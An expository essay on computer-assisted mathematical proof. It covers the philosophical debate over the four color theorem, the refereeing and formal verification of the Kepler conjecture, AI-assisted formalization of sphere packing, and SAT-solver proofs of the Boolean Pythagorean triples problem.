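100, 99, 98, …, 52, 51

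Each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, and 50 × 101 = 5050.

Tymoczko said that a proof contains everything needed for conviction. Detlefsen and Luker replied that someone who accepts 5050 as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 also has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions are right, that whoever did the calculation followed them, and that the reported answer is the one that came out. Calculating means manipulating physical marks by mechanical rules, which can go wrong on paper as well as in a machine. On this view, most proofs rest partly on experience.

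Kempe's proof supports them on one point, since readers could survey all of it and still missed the mistake. Michael Resnik also sides with Detlefsen and Luker, but he noted that the 1976 calculation was unusual because probably nobody involved knew all the mathematics, computing, electronics, chemistry and physics needed to explain fully why its output counted as evidence. He thought this made it very much like a scientific experiment.

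Tymoczko's side can answer that Gauss's proof needs much less trust than the list of assumptions suggests. A reader does not have to add up all 50 columns, because moving one column to the right adds 1 to the top number and subtracts 1 from the bottom number, so the total stays at 101. The reader then only has to multiply 50 by 101. No comparable insight lets anyone skip the reducibility tests. This is a good answer, but it shows only a difference of degree between the two proofs, and Tymoczko had claimed a difference in kind.

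A more ambitious answer separates the grounds of a proof from the conditions for following it. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, complained that some mathematicians confused the two. One of his examples, which Womack recounts, was Ernst Schröder's "Axiom of Symbolic Stability", which guarantees that symbols will stay the same in memory or on paper throughout an argument. Nobody could follow a proof whose symbols kept changing, but no theorem of arithmetic depends on their stability as a premise. Similarly, a steady hand and an attentive mind are conditions for doing Gauss's sum, while the grounds for the answer are in the columns. But Tymoczko's opponents can use this distinction too, by arguing that if a reliable memory is only a condition for following a proof, perhaps a reliable computer is as well.

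### Burge: relying on a machine without evidence about it

Tyler Burge defended a view of this kind in 1998. His argument starts from memory. Suppose a mathematician in the middle of a proof wonders whether she has already proved a lemma, a smaller result that the proof uses. She remembers that she has and carries on. Her ground for the lemma is the reasoning she remembers. She does not infer that the lemma is probably true because she remembers proving it and her memory is usually reliable. If she did, mathematical papers would have to include information about their authors' memories.

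Burge concluded that people have an a priori entitlement to rely on memory. They may trust it without first collecting evidence that it works, unless they have reason to doubt it, such as discovering that they have misremembered something. He extended this entitlement to other resources people use in reasoning, such as eyesight when they read a proof. It does not cover trusting a thermometer, because that involves more than reasoning.

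Duede and Davey defend this view and explain how it covers computers. Appel and Haken's program went through the cases as they would have done themselves, only faster and without tiring. They understood the method so well that at any moment they could, in principle, have said what the machine was doing. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. The computer did Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, so they could rely on its output much as they relied on memory. News that it had malfunctioned would have taken away their justification, but it does not follow that they first needed evidence that it was working. (Duede and Davey describe the task as four-coloring 1,834 graphs, when it was really to test configurations for reducibility. Their argument depends only on Appel and Haken having understood the method.)

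Burge can therefore distinguish the computer from Simon. Burge considered a mathematical genius whose explanations are so opaque that nobody understands them. People might trust such a person because of a good track record, but they would lack the kind of justification that Appel and Haken had, since they could not regard the genius as carrying out their own reasoning.

The disagreement with Tymoczko is partly about where the computer's reliability belongs in the argument. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* lays out the case for the theorem using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which a warrant is whatever permits the step from the data to the conclusion. Here the data is the computer's result for the maps. The warrant is that the computer had the right program and no defects, and the general reliability of the technology supports that warrant. Tymoczko thought people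 needed evidence for the warrant before they could know the theorem, while Burge thought they could assume it until something cast doubt on it.

Tymoczko's best reply concerns the tests that people run on computers. Duede and Davey agree that Appel, Haken and others had to run such tests to establish that the machine could carry out their reasoning. They hold that the tests only qualify the machine for use, and that the reasoning then justifies the theorem. But nobody could test their memory before first using it, because keeping track of the results takes memory. A mathematician can do without a computer, examine its record and decide to start trusting it, which is much more like deciding to trust a thermometer than like relying on memory.

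Most people who accept the theorem, however, have never read the program, so it is not transparent to them, and they rely on what others say. Burge can defend this reliance, since he also holds that people have a basic warrant for relying on the words of others, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* counts among the best-supported accounts of testimony. But the Martians have Simon's word too, and a pupil who accepts a theorem from a teacher may understand no more of the teacher's reasoning than the Martians understand of Simon's. If the pupil can gain a priori knowledge in this way, Burge needs a further reason why the Martians can't.

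Proof assistants make the claim of transparency easier to defend, because people can read the kernel. Duede and Davey imagine a checker that goes through a proof as a person would, so that someone could say it is now on inference 15,435, checking a particular rule. They argue that people can gain a priori knowledge from such a checker even if the proof is too long to read and came from a neural network whose workings nobody understands. This strengthens Burge's case about the program, but Tymoczko could still object that nobody can tell from reading the kernel whether a particular machine ran it correctly.

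### McEvoy's defense of the a priori

Mark McEvoy argues that a computer's calculations can form part of an a priori proof even when there are too many for people to survey. Critics had denied that computer-assisted proofs are a priori, objecting that some are unsurveyable, that people who accept them rely on empirical claims about the reliability of computers, that the machine or program might contain errors, and that running a program is an experiment. McEvoy considers each objection separately and rejects them all.

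The possibility of error is the easiest objection to dismiss, since a priori justification can be fallible. The fact that nobody can survey a proof doesn't settle whether the justification for believing it is a priori either, because we still have to explain what justifies people in accepting the steps that nobody has gone through.

The objection about experiments depends on what counts as an experiment. In *Experimental mathematics, computers and the a priori*, McEvoy discusses cases where the word fits well. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for all even numbers below 2 × 10¹⁸. This is strong support but not a proof, because infinitely many even numbers remain. The reducibility tests, by contrast, covered every configuration on Appel and Haken's list, so if the results were all as reported, the conclusion follows without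 generalizing from a sample.

McEvoy faces the same difficulty as Burge over the reliability of computers. A reply to him, *Computers as a Source of A Posteriori Knowledge in Mathematics*, concedes that the earlier literature needed correction but argues that McEvoy's defense fails. Wong is closer to McEvoy. He objects to reasoning that Tymoczko shares with Detlefsen and Luker, and outlines how people could gain a priori knowledge from computers or testimony.

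Some of the disagreement comes from applying "a priori" to different things. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori, no matter how people arrive at them. That is compatible with Tymoczko's claim, which was about how people in fact know the theorem. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people can know some necessary truths from experience, and mentioned the use of computers in mathematics when he did so. Someone might one day find a short proof of the four color theorem and know a priori what others had learned from a machine. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, so he too thought the old vocabulary was not entirely adequate.

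### Wittgenstein: a proof as a pattern to copy

Ludwig Wittgenstein said that proofs must be surveyable long before Appel and Haken, and for a different reason. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he wrote that "only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task" is called a proof. People must be able to decide with certainty whether two copies are the same proof. The copies may differ in handwriting or ink color, but not in anything essential. In *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), Felix Mühlhölzer compares this to reproducing a picture.

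Wittgenstein required proofs to be surveyable because he thought that a proof sets a norm. Once people accept that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050, anyone who adds them one by one and gets 5040 has made a mistake, and nobody treats 5040 as a finding about numbers. A chemist who repeats an experiment and gets a different result, however, may have discovered something. Shelley Stillwell, whose account Secco and Pereira discuss, observes that getting the same result is part of what it means to repeat a proof. A proof can serve as a norm only if people can tell whether they have followed it.

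A number written as a row of strokes becomes unsurveyable when the row is long. A reader can see at once whether a copy of four strokes is right, but two people who had each written 8,051 strokes would have to count them to tell whether they had written the same number. Mühlhölzer explains that Wittgenstein used this kind of point against systems that try to base mathematics on logic or set theory, because their proofs become unsurveyable. David Hilbert, who wanted to secure mathematics by studying formal proofs, held a similar view of proof but did not share Wittgenstein's critical purpose. Floyd (2023), in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, also finds in Alan Turing the idea that people must be able to communicate and reproduce a proof with certainty.

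In 1987 Stuart Shanker drew a harsher conclusion than Tymoczko's from these ideas. Tymoczko thought that mathematics had acquired a new kind of proof, but Shanker held that proofs and experiments are different in kind, so a mixture of the two makes no sense. In his view, Appel and Haken had solved the four color problem empirically but had not proved a theorem. Their papers described what a computer had done, and readers could not see the connections that a proof is supposed to make visible.

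Secco and Pereira also start from Wittgenstein, but defend the proof. They argue that people need to survey the procedure, not every step of its execution. Nobody can list all the whole numbers, but anyone who knows how to get from each number to the next has the rule that generates them. Similarly, the description of Appel and Haken's program can serve as a rule for carrying out the tests. Appel called the proof "easily replicable" because it repeats a few simple algorithms that an interested reader could program.

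This answers Shanker's complaint that the papers contain only a description. But someone can know the rule for testing configurations without knowing the results. Heesch and Shimamoto knew the test in 1971 and were still wrong about the one configuration that mattered. The proof works only if every configuration on the list passes, and people know that they all do only because machines ran the tests. Copying the proof has become easy, since anyone can duplicate a file and have a program compare the copies. But Wittgenstein was thinking of people, not programs, recognizing the pattern.

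His requirement is also doubtful as an account of the word "proof". *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) takes him to mean that the word applies only where people can agree, merely by observing a pattern, whether it has the right structure. The paper objects that people do not use the word this way, and mathematicians do call Appel and Haken's work a proof. The paper still accepts that proofs can serve as paradigms.

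People now use the four color theorem as a norm, even though it has no proof that anyone can survey. Secco and Pereira recall Wittgenstein's image of a river in which some propositions harden and form a channel for the rest. People stop testing the hardened propositions and start to test other things by them. If a program fails to color a map with four colors today, the programmer looks for a bug rather than wondering whether the map needs a fifth color.

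### Local and global surveyability

Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, distinguishes two senses of "surveyable". As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if people can verify it step by step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. By this standard the 1976 proof is globally surveyable, because a reader can see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations rules out a smallest counterexample. But the reducibility tests are not locally surveyable, and Tymoczko's argument depends on them.

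The classification of the finite simple groups has nearly the opposite problem. The theorem states that each such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. A specialist can go through any article in the proof line by line, and experts know the plan, but no one person can confirm that the articles together cover every case.

Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one large class, the quasithin groups, had no full published proof until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied one of more than a thousand pages. Readers could have checked every article in print in 1983 without finding a false step, because the problem was a missing case.

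Tymoczko spoke of proofs that members of the mathematical community can check, so he could accept the classification if those members can share the work. In 1981 Margarita Levin used this possibility to argue against him. Suppose the whole population of China carried out the calculations for some proof, each person doing a small part. If Tymoczko accepts the result as a traditional proof, he has to explain why the same calculations are an experiment when a machine does them. If he rejects it, his argument has nothing to do with computers, and many handwritten proofs also count as experiments.

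He could reply that a community does more than add up separate checks. In 1979, the year of his paper, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem through a social process. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that they meant people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use the theorem. Group theorists have done this with the classification, but nobody can do it with millions of steps inside a computer. The reply is weaker against Levin's example, where each person does a small sum and nobody discusses anything. It also seems to explain why people are confident without showing that their confidence is a priori, since a person learns from experience that other mathematicians have failed to find a mistake.

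### Memory, testimony and machines

A mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups relies on her memory for the parts of the proof she has read and on other people's word for the rest. If she also uses the four color theorem, she relies on a machine as well. The parties disagree about whether these sources of support differ in kind or only in reliability.

Detlefsen and Luker see no difference in kind between human and computer calculation, because they think both rely on experience. On their view, it is an ordinary factual question which source deserves more trust, and a well-tested machine may be more reliable than a tired expert. Burge also treats these sources alike, but thinks people can use all of them without making their knowledge empirical, provided they understand the reasoning the machine carries out.

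Tymoczko has to distinguish memory from computers, and testimony makes this difficult. If he groups testimony with memory, he has to explain why the word of a thousand strangers can support a priori knowledge when the output of a tested machine can't. If he groups it with computers, he has to accept that mathematicians knew many theorems from experience long before 1976, including most of those they had never checked themselves.

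He could still distinguish the two cases by where their support begins. Testimony about the classification leads back to people who each saw that some part of the argument followed, while testimony about the reducibility tests leads back to people who understood the program and saw it finish but did not follow most of its steps. If a priori knowledge has to begin with somebody grasping the reasoning, this is a difference in kind, however reliable the machine is. But if it is enough that a process people understand carried out the reasoning correctly, the two cases can differ only in reliability.

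## The Kepler conjecture: what happened when referees could not finish

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. It took nearly eight years to appear in full, and the referees never certified all of it. Philosophers had argued about the four color theorem after a journal published its proof, but here the referees had to decide before publication what to do about calculations they could not go through.

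The conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. In 1611 Johannes Kepler described the arrangement that cannonballs form in a pyramid, now known as the face-centered cubic packing, and asserted that no other would fit more balls into the same container. This packing repeats a cube with a ball centered at each corner and in the middle of each face. If the balls have radius 1, they touch along the diagonals of the faces, so each diagonal is 4 and each side of the cube is 2√2. An eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, which makes 8 × 1/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 4 balls in all. The density, or the share of space that the balls fill, is therefore

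4 × (4π/3) / (2√2)³ = π/√18 ≈ 0.7405.

The conjecture states that no packing is denser than Kepler's. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew this was true of packings whose centers form a lattice, but irregular packings are much harder to rule out because they can be denser in places. For example, twelve balls can surround another so that the region closer to the central ball than to any other is a regular dodecahedron. The central ball fills a larger share of this region than any ball in Kepler's packing fills of its own. A proof has to show that lower density elsewhere in the packing offsets any such gain.

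### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

László Fejes Tóth proposed the first detailed strategy for proving the conjecture in 1953 and later suggested using a computer. Hales and Ferguson's proof reduces the problem to small clusters of balls, lists the forms a counterexample could take, and rules them out one by one. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of the proof that is easier to state.

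The reduction divides space into cells whose shapes depend on the packing, and leaves a claim about a single ball and its close neighbors. A neighbor whose center is at distance t from the center of the ball, for t between 2 and 2.52, scores (2.52 − t)/0.52. The score is 1 for a neighbor that touches the ball and falls to 0 at a distance of 2.52. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In Kepler's packing the total is exactly 12, because each ball touches 12 others and the next nearest are too far away to score. The proof only has to consider clusters of at most 15 neighbors.

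Suppose some cluster scores more than 12. Its neighbors form the vertices of a graph, with edges between balls that are close together. Hales proved that such a graph must meet a long list of conditions, including that no face has more than six sides. He called graphs that meet these conditions tame. A computer search produced a list of over 5,000 graphs that included every tame one.

A graph shows which balls are close together but not the exact distances between them. To exclude a graph, a program has to show that no distances and angles satisfy all the inequalities a counterexample would have to meet. Many of these are nonlinear, so the program replaces them with looser linear ones. For example, the inequalities x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 become linear if x² is replaced by a new variable y that is only required to be at least 4. Then x + y must be at most 3 and at least 6, which is impossible.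 Since the looser system has no solution, the original has none either.

Usually the program has to multiply the inequalities by certain numbers before adding them up to reach a contradiction. These numbers serve as a certificate. An ordinary, imprecise program can look for them, and checking them takes only exact arithmetic. For about half of the graphs in the later version, the linear system was loose enough to have solutions. The program then split the problem into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a, and tried again.

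As with the four color theorem, a reader can see why these steps would be enough without being able to carry them out. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on proofs by AI, Gamburd (2026) stresses that a person devised Hales's strategy and could explain it to another person.

### Proving an inequality with rounded numbers

The proof also needs about a thousand nonlinear inequalities that hold throughout a range of values. They usually have up to six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. Computers normally round their results, and testing a million points proves nothing about the points between them. In 1993 Hales learned that interval arithmetic solves both problems. He recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that this was a key reason he put all his effort into the conjecture from January 1994.

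Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. π, for instance, becomes [3.14, 3.15]. After each operation the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the resulting interval always contains the true value.

Hales and colleagues give the example of x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2, where arctan x is the angle whose tangent is x. This angle grows with x, from just over 0.785 at 1 to just under 1.108 at 2. The smallest possible difference is therefore at least 1 − 1.108 = −0.108, and the largest is at most 2 − 0.785 = 1.215. This doesn't prove that the difference is positive. The estimate is poor because it subtracts the largest value of the arctangent from the smallest value of x, and these never occur together. Cutting the range in half reduces the problem. Since arctan 1.5 is less than 0.983,

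x − arctan x ≥ 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 for x from 1 to 1.5, and

x − arctan x ≥ 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392 for x from 1.5 to 2.

Two subtractions with rounded numbers have proved the inequality for every real number in the range.

Cutting alone would not have been enough for Hales and Ferguson, because dividing each side of a six-dimensional box into ten parts gives a million smaller boxes. They also used the rate at which a function changes. At x = 1.5, the middle of the range, the difference is at least 0.517 and its slope is at most 0.693. The slope changes at a rate of at most 0.5 anywhere in the range. Since no point is more than 0.5 from the middle, the difference can fall by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.409. It is therefore at least 0.108 throughout, and the program had to calculate only one arctangent.

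A few of the inequalities become equalities at a corner of the box, where any interval with rounded ends would extend to the wrong side of zero. The later proof handles these by calculating the value at the corner exactly, then showing that the function decreases in every direction away from it.

### Twelve referees

Hales had hoped for quick publication, partly because of the problem's history. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, had claimed a proof. Hales had published counterexamples to it, and the dispute caused bad feeling in the field for years. But the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees, and the review took longer than he had hoped.

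The referees had to deal with some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer files. The mathematics magazine *Plus* reported a comparison that likened Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory. A wrong number in a directory can be harder to notice than an episode that doesn't fit in a novel, because the wrong number looks like any other.

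According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the panel reported after four years that it was 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit". Hales and colleagues quote Jeffrey Lagarias, who explained that the nature of the proof "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". The reviewers had checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and become strongly convinced that the approach was sound.

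The figure of 99 percent was a statement of the referees' confidence after checking a sample. It can't have been a measured error rate, since nobody had a collection of similar proofs to count. The referees were right that the approach worked, but the original proof did contain an error. It was in the part written for human readers, in what Hales called the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. He and five colleagues corrected it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009).

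The *Annals* published a shortened version of about 120 pages in 2005 and put the code on its website. The full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006. The shortened version itself relies on the computer calculations, and the editors accepted the theorem without a complete check of the part that depended on them. People sometimes say that the *Annals* refused the proof because it mixed mathematics with computer code. Aaronson originally said this too in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, but added a correction after a reader pointed out that the shortened version also uses the calculations.

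### What the journal asks for

The editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. It covers only "exceptionally important" theorems. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one that a computer can handle, and referees check this part in the traditional way. They may skip a line-by-line check of the computer part and instead examine how the authors have guarded against mistakes. The editors suggest interval arithmetic against rounding errors, clear code and consistency checks against programming errors, and repeated calculations against faults in the machine.

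The editors want the code to be "surveyable", meaning that anyone interested can easily confirm that it is "essentially operating as claimed". This requirement is much weaker than the one philosophers had argued about, because it applies to the program rather than to every step it carries out. A program that someone can read in a day may carry out more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. A program could also operate "essentially" as claimed and still have a bug that affects only one case, which can be enough to break a proof like Hales's. The policy makes such a bug less likely but doesn't require anyone to rule it out.

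Under the American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017), independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations. That doesn't mean anyone has examined them. The society lets each research community set its own standards.

### The Flyspeck project

Hales grew frustrated and decided to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to give a formal proof of the conjecture, covering both the text and the programs of the original proof. The name contains the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work. They finished on August 10, 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, and the proof scripts ran to about half a million lines.

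Hales distinguishes between "scribes", who formalize a proof as faithfully as they can, and "revisionists", who rebuild it, and counts himself among the revisionists. As he made the original text more precise, it grew to almost 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal, a French mathematician, found a simpler way of dividing space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. The search for tame graphs now covered about two billion graphs, up from 20 million in an earlier formalization, and the final list had 18,762. Hales and Ferguson had used computers only after doing as much as they could by hand, but the Flyspeck team gave the computer as much of the work as possible because a proof assistant would check it.

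The team divided the proof into four parts:

| Part | Proof assistant | Amount | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | HOL Light | About 300 pages | About 5 hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 | About 15 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 | A few hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | More than 23,000, after division into smaller boxes | About 5,000 processor-hours |

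The nonlinear inequalities took so long because HOL Light's kernel had to derive every addition and multiplication as a theorem from its rules, instead of using the processor's built-in arithmetic for decimals. To make this feasible, Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the software, used a fast ordinary program to work out in advance how to cut up each box and how many digits each calculation needed. HOL Light then followed these instructions to prove the result, so a mistake in the fast program could only make the proof fail. The team ran the calculation on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014, and a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands that October gave identical results.

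The formalizers corrected hundreds of small errors, as well as the mistake in the main estimate. They also found a bug in a symmetry-based shortcut in the Java program that Hales had written to list the tame graphs. The original calculation never ran the faulty code, so its output was correct, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof. Each was a possible counterexample that nobody would have ruled out, and a reader of the list would have had no reason to notice that it was missing.

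The team noted that, because they had formalized a different proof, they could not claim to have verified the original one or its code. Flyspeck proved the conjecture, but the papers that the referees had struggled with could still contain other errors.

### What people still had to trust in 2014

Isabelle checked the list of tame graphs, and HOL Light checked the rest of the finished proof. No tool could readily transfer the Isabelle result to HOL Light, so the team translated its statement by hand and used it there as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". However, a person can compare the definitions in the two systems, which is far easier than checking the search. Both systems also took the list of graphs from the same master file.

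Isabelle translated that search into a program in another language, ran it and accepted the answer as a theorem, so it did not derive every step from its rules either. People therefore also had to trust the translation and the software that ran the program. Gonthier had avoided this by running his reducibility tests inside Coq.

The team also had to combine the nonlinear inequalities, because many copies of HOL Light had proved them in parallel. They modified HOL Light to accept a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the statement, and of all the definitions and axioms behind it, matched exactly. Trusting the proof therefore meant trusting the modified program as well as the ordinary kernels and the hardware. To guard against errors in HOL Light itself, Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant. He argued that anyone auditing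 such a proof should assume that its authors might have cheated, rather than rely on an innocent error being improbable.

People also had to read the statement. The team kept it simple by counting balls instead of measuring volumes. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that any container of radius r ≥ 1 around a fixed point holds at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centers. A ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the density, apart from effects at the edge. The density is therefore at most π/√18 + c/r, and the extra term disappears as the container grows. To show that the symbols in the statement have their usual meanings, the team also proved a list of familiar facts about them, such as that the square root of a nonnegative number, squared, gives back that number.

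Hales and colleagues point out that only a small part of an audit requires specialized mathematical knowledge, and that any trained user of the two proof assistants can do the rest.

### AI and sphere packing in higher dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions places the centers on a highly symmetrical lattice called E₈. Its density is π⁴/384, or about 0.254. Her proof uses a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies instead of checking thousands of cases. The theorem applies to functions f that are zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative. For any such function, no packing can be denser than f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of diameter 1, which in eight dimensions is π⁴/6144. Viazovska found a function for which, after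 rescaling, f(0)/f̂(0) is 16, so the bound is 16 × π⁴/6144 = π⁴/384, the density of E₈.

In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize this proof in Lean. They and their collaborators wrote about 20,000 lines of code and a blueprint, which is a detailed prose plan of the proof. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system made by Math, Inc., completed the formal proof in five days, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The code grew to 80,000 lines before later editing reduced it to 60,000.

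Math, Inc. (2026) also announced a formal proof for 24 dimensions, where the densest packing uses the Leech lattice. Viazovska and others had proved this result soon after the eight-dimensional one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss had no blueprint this time and worked from the original paper, and that the code for both results is about 200,000 lines long. Gauss had completed the eight-dimensional proof in five days, while Flyspeck took more than eleven years. But Flyspeck involved a much larger calculation, and its members had to develop many of the methods and libraries themselves.

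Unlike Hales, Viazovska did not need a computer to convince her colleagues. Avigad, whom Hariharan and colleagues quote, wrote that the correctness of her result "was never in doubt", and that the participants wanted to understand it better and build libraries for future work. Gauss's code was less useful for this because some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and it often repeated arguments that a person would have turned into a reusable lemma. Hariharan and colleagues found it harder to clean up the code than to generate it. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but they were still investigating how closely Gauss had followed the intended proof.

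Newer work on packing also has to decide how much to check in the kernel. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026) uses Lean to check several finite parts of its argument. For one exhaustive search, Lean compiles and runs a program, so people have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel, much as they did with Flyspeck's graph search.

In June 2026, the Kepler conjecture was still listed as unsolved among test problems for AI systems that write formal proofs, according to Lean's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* page. Lean's main library lacked both a definition of packing density and the kind of certified interval arithmetic that Flyspeck used. A complete proof in Lean would put all the parts in one system and remove the need for the hand translation.

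## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem: a 200-terabyte proof

People planned the proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and computers worked through the cases. For the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, programs also chose the cases.

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether it is possible to color every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Coloring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue doesn't work, because 6, 8 and 10 form a triple and are all even. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham were discussing the question by the mid-1970s, and Graham later offered $100 for an answer.

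In 2015 Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet colored the numbers up to 7,664. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. No coloring exists for all the whole numbers either, since it would include a coloring of the first 7,825.

The first half of this result is easy to confirm. One program can find a valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a minute, and another can check it in a second. Proving the second half requires ruling out every coloring of the numbers up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ of these, a number with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one by one.

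### A smaller problem by hand

The equation a + b = c gives a similar problem that is small enough to do by hand. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, shows that two colors cannot avoid a one-color solution among the numbers from 1 to 5, where a and b may be equal. Suppose that 1 is red. Then:

- 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
- 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
- 3 is blue, because 1 + 3 = 4.
- 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

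If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colors exchanged. These few steps exclude all 32 colorings because the first choice forces every other color. The 200-terabyte proof consists almost entirely of steps like these, but with many more choices.

### Turning triples into clauses

Heule and his colleagues gave the problem to SAT solvers, which work with true-or-false variables. For each number n, the variable xₙ is true if n is red and false if n is blue. The constraints take the form of clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Each triple needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

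x₃ or x₄ or x₅

not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅.

The first requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the second requires at least one to be blue.

The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, which give 18,944 clauses. Many of these clauses are unnecessary. If a number belongs to only one triple, the solver can ignore that triple, color the other numbers, and then choose a color for that number that keeps the triple from being all one color. Removing a triple may leave another number in only one triple, so this step can be repeated. It eliminated 2,136 triples and left 3,745 numbers to color.

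When all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one must be true. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, the second clause forces 5 to be blue, which may in turn force the colors of other numbers. Computer scientists call this unit propagation, and it settled the small problem once 1 was red.

When nothing more is forced, the solver guesses a color. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a new clause, called a learned clause, that rules out that combination. The search ends when the solver derives the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. The list of learned clauses is then a proof that no coloring exists.

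### How a checker confirms a learned clause

A checker can verify a clause without information about how the solver found it. It sets every alternative in the clause to false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, work through an example with the equation a + b = c, this time requiring a and b to be different. Two colors are enough for the numbers from 1 to 8, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue, but not for the numbers from 1 to 9. The first learned clause in their proof states that 1 is red or 3 is red. To check it, a program assumes that both are blue:

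- 2 is red, because 1 + 2 = 3.
- 4 is red, because 1 + 3 = 4.
- 6 is blue, because 2 + 4 = 6.
- 7 is red, because 1 + 6 = 7.
- 9 is red, because 3 + 6 = 9.

But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three numbers are now red. The clause is therefore correct, and later steps can use it. The second clause is "1 is red or 5 is red", and it follows from the first two that 1 must be red, which is the third clause. Three more clauses complete the proof, and the last is empty. The six clauses replace a search through 512 colorings.

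The assumption that 1 is red in the small problem does not follow from anything, since 1 could just as well be blue, so it needs a different check. It is harmless because swapping the colors turns any solution with 1 blue into one with 1 red. Heule and colleagues similarly made 2,520 red, because it occurs in more triples than any other number. Their proof format, DRAT, allows steps that remove solutions, provided that at least one solution would remain if there were any to begin with, and the checker tests this condition too.

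Programmers can easily make mistakes with such steps. Heule recalls in *Brute trust* that Armin Biere, who wrote some of the most reliable solvers, had tested a technique of this kind on a million small problems and considered it "experimentally correct". Heule and others still worried about it. With a certificate, nobody has to decide whether a million tests are enough, because the checker examines the steps the solver actually took.

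### A million subproblems

Solvers that rely on learned clauses work best when a short route to a contradiction exists. The triples problem had no such route at the start, so Heule and colleagues used cube-and-conquer, in which one program splits the problem until the parts have short refutations and a second program solves the parts.

A cube is a list of assumptions that defines one part. For example, the cubes "1 is red", "1 is blue and 3 is red" and "1 is blue and 3 is blue" together cover every coloring. The first program tries both colors for a number and measures how much each simplifies the clauses. It then splits on a number for which both colors simplify them a lot. Heule and colleagues adjusted the formula for this measurement by hand, which reduced the estimated computing time from 300,000 processor-hours to about 35,000.

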